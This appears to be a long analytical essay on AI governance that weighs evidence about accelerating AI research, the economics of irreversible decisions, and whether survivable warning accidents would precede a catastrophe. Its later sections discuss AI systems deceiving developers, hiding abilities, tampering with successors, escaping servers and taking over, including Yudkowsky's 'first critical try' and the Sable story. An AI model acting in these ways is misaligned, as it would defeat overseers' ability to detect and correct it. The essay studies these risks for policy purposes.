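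If AI progress before the explosion amounts to about a tenfold gain in effective computing power each year, the rough ceiling of 16 orders of magnitude equals about 16 years of progress at that rate. In that case, software alone could not deliver the sixty years of progress in the last cell of the table above. The explosion would still end long before a six-year negotiation did, so governments would be regulating whatever it had produced.

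### The evidence of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI systems that design their own successors. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete was doubling about every four months. Claude's coding tool solved 76 per cent of open-ended problems in May 2026, up from less than 20 per cent in September 2025.

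*RSI Is the New AGI* describes the three scenarios in Anthropic's essay. AI might stay below the best human engineers, it might keep speeding up engineering while people retain control of research, or it might become able to improve itself. Anthropic thought the second scenario was the most likely and did not conclude that an explosion had begun. It also said that research taste, the judgment of which ideas are worth pursuing, was among the hardest things for AI.

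More code is weak evidence of faster research. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and the other half cannot be sped up, then instant code only doubles the researcher's output. Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, has argued that when code becomes easier to produce, people use it to try more marginal ideas, and the number of good ideas does not rise in proportion, though some colleagues disagree.

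To measure the acceleration itself, METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That is about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year, or *c* ≈ 2.

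The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. It varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration is even more tentative. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

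The speed-up may also have a more mundane explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through trial and error to work through problems at length. Coding agents were too weak then to explain that doubling. Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same one-off gain a year later. If so, the faster pace is little evidence of AI improving AI. This explanation fits the public scores fairly well, and it would also explain why the speed-up looks smaller across the whole industry. But METR saw data that nostalgebraist did not, and still attributed most of the continuing acceleration to AI.

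If METR is right, researchers are getting far more help than a factor of two suggests. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reasons that software is only one source of progress, so doubling overall progress would require software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. In her simple model, where labour counts for half, that requires four to nine times as much labour. The figure rises to about ten after accounting for faster progress using up easy ideas sooner.

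Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. These reports are weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that a staff survey on AI use provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because people answer such questions unreliably.

Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson is more cautious. He thinks METR's findings suggest that full automation of AI research is closer, but are only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating after that. A doubling of pace without a matching acceleration in computing power rules out the strictest version of the argument that computing power is a bottleneck. But computing power could still run short a bit later, and the benefits of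 some algorithms may appear only in training runs larger than anyone can yet afford. Davidson calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable", but says that even without one, automating AI research would make progress two or three times faster, and "we can't handle that."

AI could double the pace of progress (*c* = 2) while people still choose which ideas to try. Much of the work in an AI laboratory is implementing, debugging and measuring, and AI can speed this up a great deal. The automated researchers in Davidson and Houlden's model also have to choose the ideas, which takes the research taste that Anthropic counted among the hardest things for AI.

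### Loss, capability and danger

In late November 2026, Jakub Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed it as a shared measure of progress for the industry. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. With natural logarithms, the usual convention, a loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 40 per cent, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 per cent.

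OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities to emerge between 0.70 and 0.68.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take two years and nine months at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, slightly less time than governments needed to adopt the treaties after Chernobyl.

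Putting *c* = 7 into the formula would be a mistake, because the break in the line may be partly a delayed catch-up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of computing power available. If so, the line should flatten again once that backlog clears. The measurement may also be flawed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data.

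A larger problem is that loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Mowshowitz notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came nearly three years later. Anyone tracking only loss would have concluded that OpenAI was making no progress during one of the fastest periods of progress in the field's history.

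In 2026 the mismatch was reversed, with loss breaking sharply from its trend while two broad indices of capability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR researchers' hypothesis, put forward on 5 December, that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use long outputs. Until someone explains the gap, the capability scores are the better guide to *c*, and they suggest a value of about 2 or less.

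How much harm an AI system could do depends on its capabilities, but also on what it tends to do when nobody is checking, who can use it, how well its developer guards it, and how prepared the potential victims are. For example, METR agreed in its second report on Anthropic, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July were low, even though it found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

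Danger can also grow while pre-training loss stays flat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They also show that perplexity is easy to make meaningless, since a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. An institution that relied on loss alone for warnings could therefore get false alarms and miss real dangers.

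### AI at the speed of adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption, not laboratory progress, sets the pace of AI's economic and social effects, good and bad. They separate the invention of AI methods, which benchmarks mostly measure, from the development of useful applications, and both of these from adoption. Adoption requires people and organisations to change how they work, and it moves at the speed of human institutions.

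Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factories gained little from it for decades, because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor did not help much. The big gains came when owners redesigned whole buildings around the flow of production and trained workers differently. In medicine and other dangerous fields, other obstacles also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis that looked good in development but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Hospitals with such an experience will be slow to hand decisions to the next system.

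On this view, the *c* that matters for governments is the speed-up in adoption, which may be close to 1 even if laboratories are moving ten times as fast. Institutions would then have years to see harms, argue about them and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, including better incident reporting and stronger defences, over drastic restrictions on who can develop AI. A modest international body is fairly well suited to building resilience.

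Their argument is persuasive for effects that can happen only through adoption. AI cannot replace most accountants until accounting firms change how they work, and a government watching this happen would have time to extend unemployment benefits. The argument also helps correct an unstated assumption in the table above, that danger grows as AI progresses.

However, the same evidence also implies a longer *T*. If hospitals and factories take decades to reorganise around a new technology, there is little reason to expect inspectorates and foreign ministries to be quicker. Slow adoption gives institutions more time only where the harm also depends on adoption.

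Slow adoption often doesn't delay misuse. A criminal group can start using a new model for hacking on the day it gets access, while the water company it attacks may need a year to replace its software. In such cases slow adoption makes things worse, because careful organisations adopt more slowly than attackers.

Some dangers could also arise inside an AI laboratory before anyone outside it adopts the technology. A developer might use an unreleased model to write its code, run its experiments and help train the next model. The unreleased model could then deceive its developers, weaken the security of the systems it works on or tamper with its successor. Laboratories also adopt AI unusually quickly. At Anthropic, Claude went from writing almost none of the company's code to writing most of it in about fifteen months, while electric motors took decades to make a comparable change to factories.

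Narayanan and Kapoor answer that capability is different from power. A capable system in a laboratory can do only what its surroundings allow, and developers can limit its permissions, monitor it and keep people in charge of important decisions. They expect controlling AI in these ways to make up a growing share of human work. This distinction is a good reason to doubt that a capable model would automatically escape or take over. But their argument relies on companies keeping those limits while they compete to automate their own research, and people who review ten times as much work have less time for each piece.

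The time available to respond to a danger of this kind starts running out when the developer first uses the system internally. Governments might hear of it months later, when the company releases the model or admits that something has gone wrong. At *c* = 10, a three-month delay would allow as much progress as two and a half years did at the former pace.

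## Catastrophes too large or irreversible to learn from

Governments may be unable to learn from a disaster even if they have plenty of time afterward. The disaster may have killed the people who would have responded, taken away their freedom to act, or had a cause that nobody can undo. How much harm a disaster does is a poor guide to whether any of these is true.

| Event | Immediate harm | Can people recover from it or reverse it? | What institutions lose |
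|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pandemic | Vast | Yes, at great cost | Staff, money and time, but not the ability to respond |
| Public release of a dangerous model's weights | Possibly none that day | Nobody can recall the copies | The ability to undo the cause |
| Permanent dictatorship | Possibly few deaths | No | The freedom to act |
| Human extinction | Total | No | The people who would respond, and everything else with them |

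The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population. About thirty years after it arrived, the city of Ragusa (now Dubrovnik) began isolating travellers arriving from infected places, an early form of quarantine. The deaths were irreversible, but the plague was endurable in Bostrom's terms, and Ragusa still had a government that could use what it had learned.

Releasing a model's weights, by contrast, is irreversible without being a decisive failure, although it could lead to one. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that can help people design pathogens. Thousands of people download them, and for months nothing happens. A regulator that discovers the danger can still investigate, block the next release and tell hospitals to prepare, but it cannot get the copies back.

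A small group might use AI to set up a permanent dictatorship, by watching everyone and replacing the soldiers and officials whose refusal to obey has brought down dictators in the past. Citizens could understand what had gone wrong and know which law would have prevented it, but have no way to pass that law.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the size of a catastrophe from its permanence. It calculates the risk of permanent disaster through catastrophe by multiplying the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that it would be permanent. (It counts disasters that might arrive without a catastrophe, such as a quiet dictatorship, separately.) Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent and one in ten would be permanent, so the combined risk is 1 per cent. Better hospitals and backup systems then cut the chance of a catastrophe to 4 per cent, mostly by preventing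 recoverable ones, so that one in five of the rest would be permanent. The combined risk falls to 0.8 per cent, even though any catastrophe that does happen is now twice as likely to be permanent. However, institutions that grow by responding to recoverable catastrophes would have fewer to learn from.

### Degrees of irreversibility

In one sense everything is irreversible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of someone who plays tennis for an afternoon instead of working and never gets the afternoon back. He suggests that reversibility may be "a continuum, not a dichotomy", and that the useful question is how much it would cost to reverse something. People can replant a lost forest at a cost, though the new one may have different wildlife.

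Physical irreversibility is the firmest kind, because no known process restores a dead person or, so far, an extinct species.

A change is technically irreversible when people lack the tools to undo it, even if it could be undone in principle. For example, once a file has been widely copied, people may be unable to find and delete every copy. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu, 2026) argues that earlier dangerous technologies spread slowly because they needed a lot of capital, physical materials and specialised suppliers, whereas people can copy an improvement in AI and build it into their work at little extra cost. The spread of ideas is also hard to undo, since even a government that confiscates chips cannot make researchers forget a more efficient way to train a model.

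A change is politically irreversible when the tools to reverse it exist but the people who could use them will not, or cannot agree to. The economists Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once secondary schools use language models, withdrawing them may be impossible, even if they turn out to harm learning. "Impossible" here means that a school district can ban chatbots if it is willing to put up with the complaints and the cheating, but nobody expects it to do so.

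Whether the release of a model's weights can be reversed depends partly on the cost. If a published model needed a large data centre to run, governments could in theory stop it by closing every large data centre. That would be hugely expensive, but people might pay for it if the alternative were bad enough. If the model ran on a laptop, no government could afford a search thorough enough to find every copy, so the release would be irreversible in practice.

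The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that some effects also fade without anybody reversing them. A published model that is good at hacking becomes less dangerous as defenders get better models and repair their software. The danger from a published recipe for a pathogen probably fades much more slowly, because people's immune systems can't be updated the way software can.

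Sunstein also describes a separate kind of irreversibility, in which the lost thing is unique and money is the wrong kind of compensation for it. He has endangered species in mind, but political freedom is another good example. People living under a permanent dictatorship might be richer than before, but the extra income would not replace the freedom they had lost.

### The value of waiting

Two papers explain why irreversibility should change a decision even for someone who is not averse to risk. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both cases, officials did not know how valuable the forest would turn out to be. If they preserved it and later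 learned that it was worth little, they could still cut it down, but they could not restore a forest they had cut down if they later learned that it was valuable.

In a purely illustrative example, an activity yields 10 in each of two periods, but has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case it nets −100 in the second period. At the start of the second period, everyone learns whether it is harmful.

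| Choice | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now, can stop on learning of harm | 10 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 | 18 |
| Start now, cannot stop | 10 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 | −2 |
| Wait one period, then start only if harmless | 0 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 | 8 |

The chance and size of the harm are the same in every row. Starting now is 10 better than waiting if people can stop, and 10 worse if they cannot.

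Waiting can be right even when starting irrevocably looks worthwhile. If the chance of harm is 15 per cent, starting irrevocably is worth 3.5 on average, so an official who compares only "start now" with "never start" will start, even though waiting is worth 8.5. Henry proved more generally that officials who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible decisions too often. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe the correction as a shadow tax on the irreversible choice, equal to the value of the information that the choice would waste. Here the tax is 8.5, which lowers the value of starting from 3.5 to −5.

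An irreversible action can still be the right choice. In the example, starting irrevocably is better than waiting whenever the chance of harm is below 10 per cent, because the extra 10 from the first period then outweighs the expected loss. An official who ignored the option of waiting would start whenever the chance was below about 18 per cent, and so would wrongly start when it was between 10 and 18 per cent.

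If the harm were −10,000 instead of −100, the chance of it would have to be below 0.1 per cent for an irrevocable start to make sense. So irreversibility makes waiting worth considering, and the size of the harm determines how small a chance of it would justify the wait. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it can fail, for example when people are very reluctant to move consumption from one period to another.

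In the example, people put off the dangerous activity while they learn. Governments that set up a modest AI body and wait for an incident before strengthening it are instead putting off the restrictions, while companies carry on with the activity. If the activity is irreversible, these governments are not keeping their options open. Sunstein makes the same criticism of people who wanted more research on climate change before anyone cut emissions.

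Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, add that the case for intervening can weaken as the evidence improves. Closing borders early in a pandemic may contain the disease even when information is poor, while waiting for excellent information may mean that closing them achieves little. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, takes this reasoning furthest. Because nobody can reliably predict when a system will acquire dangerous capabilities, it proposes setting conservative limits and stopping before anyone trains such a system.

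### What people learn by waiting

Waiting only helps if people learn something in the meantime, and the OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes this a condition of the whole theory. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that arrives independently of the activity from information that only the activity can produce. A company looking for oil off California has to drill some wells, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of rainforest plants without anyone clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought environmental decisions were more often like the rainforest case.

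Economists working on AI now disagree for much the same reason. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a planner who decides, on society's behalf, when each sector should adopt a technology that makes output grow faster but might turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some sectors cannot switch back. In the model, the planner does best to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage, and to speed up as years pass without one. Private firms adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

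In a numerical example in their 2023 working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will eventually happen. If it does, it arrives after twenty years on average, and half of the sectors using the new technology cannot then stop using it. The old technology grows at 2 per cent a year. If the new one grows at 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years; at 3.8 per cent, it should take almost 60.

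In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly because they assume that damage grows in step with the technology's capabilities. In a sector in the middle of their range, a disaster would do damage worth three times the sector's output every year. At the start, the yearly chance of a disaster that leaves this sector stuck is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or half a per cent. With growth of 2.6 per cent, being stuck for ever costs about 190 years of the sector's current output, so the expected loss from using the technology for one year is almost a full year's output. With growth of 3.8 per cent, being stuck costs about 1,050 years of output.

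Most of that jump comes from the discount rate. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4 per cent a year, so damage that grows at 3.8 per cent a year barely shrinks in present value. The sixty-year figure depends heavily on these two assumed rates being nearly equal and is not reliable as a forecast. The irreversibility is also essential. If every sector could switch back, the planner would adopt the technology wherever it was more productive and drop it when the disaster came.

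The planner also learns just from the passage of time. After twenty years without a disaster, the estimated risk falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent, whether or not anyone has used the technology. This assumption is doubtful for AI, because a new system might cross a capability threshold.

Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that assumption and reaches quite different advice. In his model, people discover harm only by using AI, and the more widely they use it, the more likely they are to notice. If they can reverse the adoption, the chance to learn is a reason to adopt faster. If they can't, optimists who would otherwise have adopted AI everywhere should hold back a bit, while pessimists who would otherwise have adopted none may want to try some to find out whether it is harmful.

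The illustrative numbers from earlier show how a small trial can change the pessimist's conclusion. Suppose the activity is irreversible, the chance of harm is 20 per cent, and waiting teaches nothing. Starting at full size is worth −2, so doing nothing is better if those are the only options. A trial is better still if people can start at a tenth of full size and this always reveals whether the activity is harmful. The trial yields 1 in the first period. In the second, people expand and gain 10 if the activity is harmless, or are stuck with a loss of 10 if it is harmful. The second period is therefore worth 6 on average, which makes the trial worth 7 in total.

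If a tenth-size trial has only a one in ten chance of revealing the harm, as in Gans's model, the trial is worth about −0.2. A trial that reveals no harm does not reassure people enough to expand, so they are left with a small activity that is probably harmless but might be terrible. Fisher and Hanemann had already said that the result depends on how much information a small amount of development produces.

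AI companies can often choose how large a trial to run. A company can offer a model through its own servers to a few hundred testers, watch what they do, and withdraw it if necessary. It cannot first try a public release of the model's weights on a small scale. Some dangers, such as what people do after removing the safeguards, may appear only once the weights are public, although the company can try to simulate them beforehand.

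Gans was writing mainly about job losses, misinformation and cyber threats, where real use reveals effects that a laboratory would miss. His example is AI in education, which might demotivate students at first but also give them new ways to learn. His reasoning does not extend to extinction or permanent dictatorship, because his planner always survives to see the results and can still act on them. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner also survives the disaster and goes back to running the economy. Both models therefore cover serious, irreversible harm but not the cases in which learning stops.

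Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning by using with learning by waiting. They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company may scale up its technology in each period, which the regulator revises as news arrives. They prove that this gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. The company in their model is more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm, so the limit only needs to stop it going too fast. If even this company chooses to go slower than the limit, it has probably learned something worrying, and society is better off letting it slow down.

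The proof is elegant, but it assumes a regulator who can observe how far the technology has scaled and enforce a hard cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the cap and how anyone would monitor it, and these questions are most of the problem for a body with a narrow mandate.

Waiting can also give people time to make the technology safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) models the irreversible loss of human control over AI. Part of the risk builds up each month that people use a dangerous model, and part comes with each advance in capability. Slowing down without learning anything therefore adds months of exposure to existing models without changing the risk from the advances.

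Gan uses guesses published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe during an 18-month sprint to AI that surpasses top experts at nearly everything. The regulator wants to cap the monthly risk and to delay development by no more than 12 months, so that a rival does not catch up. To meet the cap, safety research must make the final model 57 times less dangerous. This would take about 17 of the 30 months available if all the company's computing power went into safety research. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the risk cap and the delay limit.

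A company that did its safety research first and then developed its models at the usual pace could cut the risk from 75 per cent to 8 per cent, even if the research were only just productive enough to meet both goals this way. The calculation shows that a regulator would need to know how productive safety research is, but nobody has measured this yet.

### Irreversible losses from delay

Delay also has victims, as Wildavsky argued, and their deaths are irreversible too. Bostrom, despite his earlier warnings about existential risk, makes this case strongly in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", the condition being ordinary ageing and disease. He also says one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2026).

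A rough calculation shows how strong this objection is. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Suppose, generously, that superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then mean the deaths of about 0.75 per cent of the people now alive. Counting only those people, and counting every life equally, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. It would do so only if people learned something during that year, but a year of productive safety research could easily be enough if the danger is anywhere near Gan's figures.

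This rules out waiting indefinitely for small gains in safety, but Bostrom counts only people who already exist. In the preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he left out the perspective of minimising existential risk and that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will accept a much longer delay for the same reduction in risk, because a delay of a few years would do those generations little harm compared with extinction, which would prevent them from existing.

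The worked example already counts forgone benefits as the 10 that people give up by waiting. If the first period yielded more than 20 instead, starting would be right even though nobody could stop. The objection therefore changes the numbers but not the method. People who wait a year can also still build the technology, whereas extinction would leave nobody to make any further choices.

The asymmetry weakens if the delay becomes permanent, and rules can be hard to repeal. Sunstein writes that regulators are often dealing with "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", because regulation can have irreversible effects too. He points out that efforts to reduce fossil fuel use may increase dependence on nuclear power, which has its own irreversible dangers, and that companies cannot recover the money they spend on complying.

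Existing AI rules differ a good deal in how easily they can be changed or revoked. Kolt and colleagues note that President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025. The EU's AI Act is harder to change, although it includes procedures for amending some important provisions. A treaty could be harder still if every member had to agree to relax it. An international body strong enough to enforce a ban would itself need limits, because someone might use it to make a dictatorship permanent.

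Governments can reduce this problem by writing an end date into the rule, so that it lapses unless they renew it. According to the proposed superintelligence treaty, a pause of about five years might reduce risk substantially but might not be enough. Companies can prepare to race on the day the rule ends, and any government that wants the race can refuse to renew it. But an end date makes the restriction reversible if the fears prove wrong, unlike the publication of a model or the extinction of a species.

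## Whether survivable accidents would come first

A modest AI institution can grow only if the accidents that strengthen it happen before the failure it exists to prevent. Small failures have already happened. Chatbots have fed the delusions of vulnerable users, and models in laboratory tests have cheated, lied and tried to escape their servers. The disagreement is about whether there will first be an accident bad enough to alarm governments and similar enough to a decisive failure that they can learn from it how to prevent one.

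### Gradual progress and clumsy failures

The main reason to expect such an accident is that AI tends to improve in steps. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is a prominent defender of a gradual "takeoff", the transition from AI roughly as capable as people to AI far more capable. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he still expects AI to go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it beyond recognition in years, possibly months, but with each system only somewhat better than the one before. He therefore expects that by the time an AI system can design molecular machines that overpower humanity, people will have seen earlier systems do slightly less impressive things.

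An AI system might try to hide its abilities until it was ready to use them. Christiano thinks training works against this, because developers constantly adjust their models to do better on hard tasks, and a model that held back would do worse. He also expects AI to get better at improving itself gradually, with no threshold at which everything changes.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a similar case in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). In that book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone. Barak replies that companies keep releasing new models, each working on longer tasks with more independence. He sees many intermediate points between a model that leaks private data and one that kills everyone, and expects accidents well before that extreme. He adds that people can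 use each generation of AI to defend against the dangers of the next.

Weak systems should also be bad at taking over. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book in *More Was Possible*, later argued in an exchange about the review that no particular level of intelligence enables a system to conquer the world. Success also depends on how people and other AI systems respond, and on things that thinking alone may not supply. Takeover stories often involve engineered organisms, but the biologists Collier consulted were extremely sceptical that anyone could make these without many slow experiments. There may therefore be a long period in which AI systems outperform human experts but would fail if they tried to seize control.

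Christiano does not treat any of this as guaranteed. He thinks there may never be a "fire alarm", an event that makes nearly everyone agree about the danger, and that an AI catastrophe could well look like an abrupt coup. His gradualism is a good reason to expect evidence in advance, but it gives less support for expecting an accident that nobody can explain away.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the opposing argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that above some level of capability, an AI system with bad aims could kill everyone. He calls the first time people run a system above that level the "first critical try". If that system's aims are bad, nobody will be left to find the mistake and build a better one. Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having only one try. He says that with unlimited retries,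 people would work out within a hundred years which ideas were right.

He accepts that developers can learn from weaker systems, but doubts that the lessons will carry over. Developers usually correct a model by observing what it does and training it to do something else. They cannot do this with a model whose mistakes are lethal, so they have to train a safe one and hope its good behaviour survives as it becomes more capable. A stronger system has options that the weaker one lacked, and a problem that developers thought they had fixed may come back. Some problems may not appear at all until the system is dangerous. For example, nobody can observe what a model does with the power to get rid of its operators until it has that power.

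Deception makes this worse. Suppose AI systems at some point begin to act better than they are, and that this problem is about average in how early it appears. Yudkowsky points out that about half of the other problems would then appear later, when developers could no longer trust what they saw. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance, and that solving it would let them see the later problems and work on them. If they fail to solve it, he argues, the later problems hardly matter, because people have already lost. This answers Yudkowsky's point about the later problems, but it means the outcome depends heavily on solving deception.

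In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that harm need not grow in step with AI capability, just as primates a tenth of the way to being human did not get a tenth of the way to the Moon. A disaster that people survived would almost certainly come from an AI system much weaker than a superintelligence, so it might fail the resemblance condition. For example, if a terrorist used a chatbot to design a virus, governments would learn about misuse but not much about AI systems with aims of their own.

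In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a space probe. NASA launched Mars Observer in 1992 and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes and understood the physics very well, but its tests on Earth had not reproduced such a long period of weightlessness. Yudkowsky expects the gap between AI systems that cannot kill everyone and ones that can to be much bigger than the gap between NASA's tests and the flight. Developers also understand their models far less well than NASA understood its probe.

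Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but objects that Yudkowsky often slides from this to the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment beforehand. Researchers can already learn a lot by trial and error on small-scale examples of alignment failures. However, companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so they will not be forced to solve it in time. Christiano concludes that this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not so much harder for scientists.

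In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn something from weaker AI, but argues that they may not learn enough. The dispute is therefore about how much of what they learn will carry over to stronger AI. One commenter on the essay observed that historical analogies cannot provide that estimate. The loss of the Mars Observer spacecraft, for example, shows that careful people with good theories can still fail, but not how often they do.

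The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), shows that a critical try is not necessarily worrying. Drinking from a new bottle of water is one, because a person killed by poison in it could not learn from the mistake, but the water is almost certainly fine. People also landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after practising in settings where mistakes mattered less. Yudkowsky's argument therefore needs a further claim, that developers cannot learn enough in safer settings. For Carlsmith, a particularly important reason to believe this is that AI systems might actively work against attempts to learn about their motives. Tests of NASA's valve may have missed the conditions in which it failed, but tests of an AI system could also mislead because the system was trying to pass them.

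Carlsmith also questions whether any single system has to be capable of taking over alone. People might prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one system. A takeover by several AI systems working together would be harder to rule out, because people would probably rely on some powerful systems to restrain others. AI systems could also take power from people without coordinating, if enough of them escaped or seized resources separately. People might regain full control between two such escapes if they happened six months apart, but might not if they happened within days of each other.

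An uncoordinated takeover spread over years would involve many incidents that people could survive, investigate and treat as warnings, while a single system able to take over alone might not cause any.

### Silence without a sudden jump

In a story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the developers of an AI system called Sable leave it thinking for sixteen hours overnight. It forms a plan to escape and takes over the world within months. Collier argues that the story needs a radical discontinuity between Sable and earlier AI systems, because otherwise people would have learned something about how to contain Sable from the earlier systems' failures.

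Defenders of the book reply that Sable is not a new kind of model, because earlier models in the story also think about avoiding retraining. Sable is the first one clever enough to act on the idea. A comment quoted on the page for *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have written a new book* adds that the plot does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Sable considers making itself much smarter but decides it can't yet, because it has not solved its own alignment problem.

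Collier's reading of the story is reasonable, since several technical advances arrive together in one training run. But warnings could also be absent if every ability grew smoothly. Sailors planning a mutiny need enough strength to win, enough discretion to keep the plan secret, and enough judgment to know when they are ready. If they have discretion and judgment before they have strength, the captain sees nothing until the mutiny succeeds, even if they gain only one recruit a week. Likewise, an AI system that could hide its aims and judge its chances before it could win would have little reason to try too early.

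Barak thinks AI systems are unlikely to be this patient. A model would have to be willing to act covertly but want nothing it could get by deception in the meantime. It would also have to identify with later models, because its developer would probably replace it before it had a chance to act. He expects the tendency to pursue hidden aims to change continuously from one generation to the next, so people would notice it in real use well before a catastrophe.

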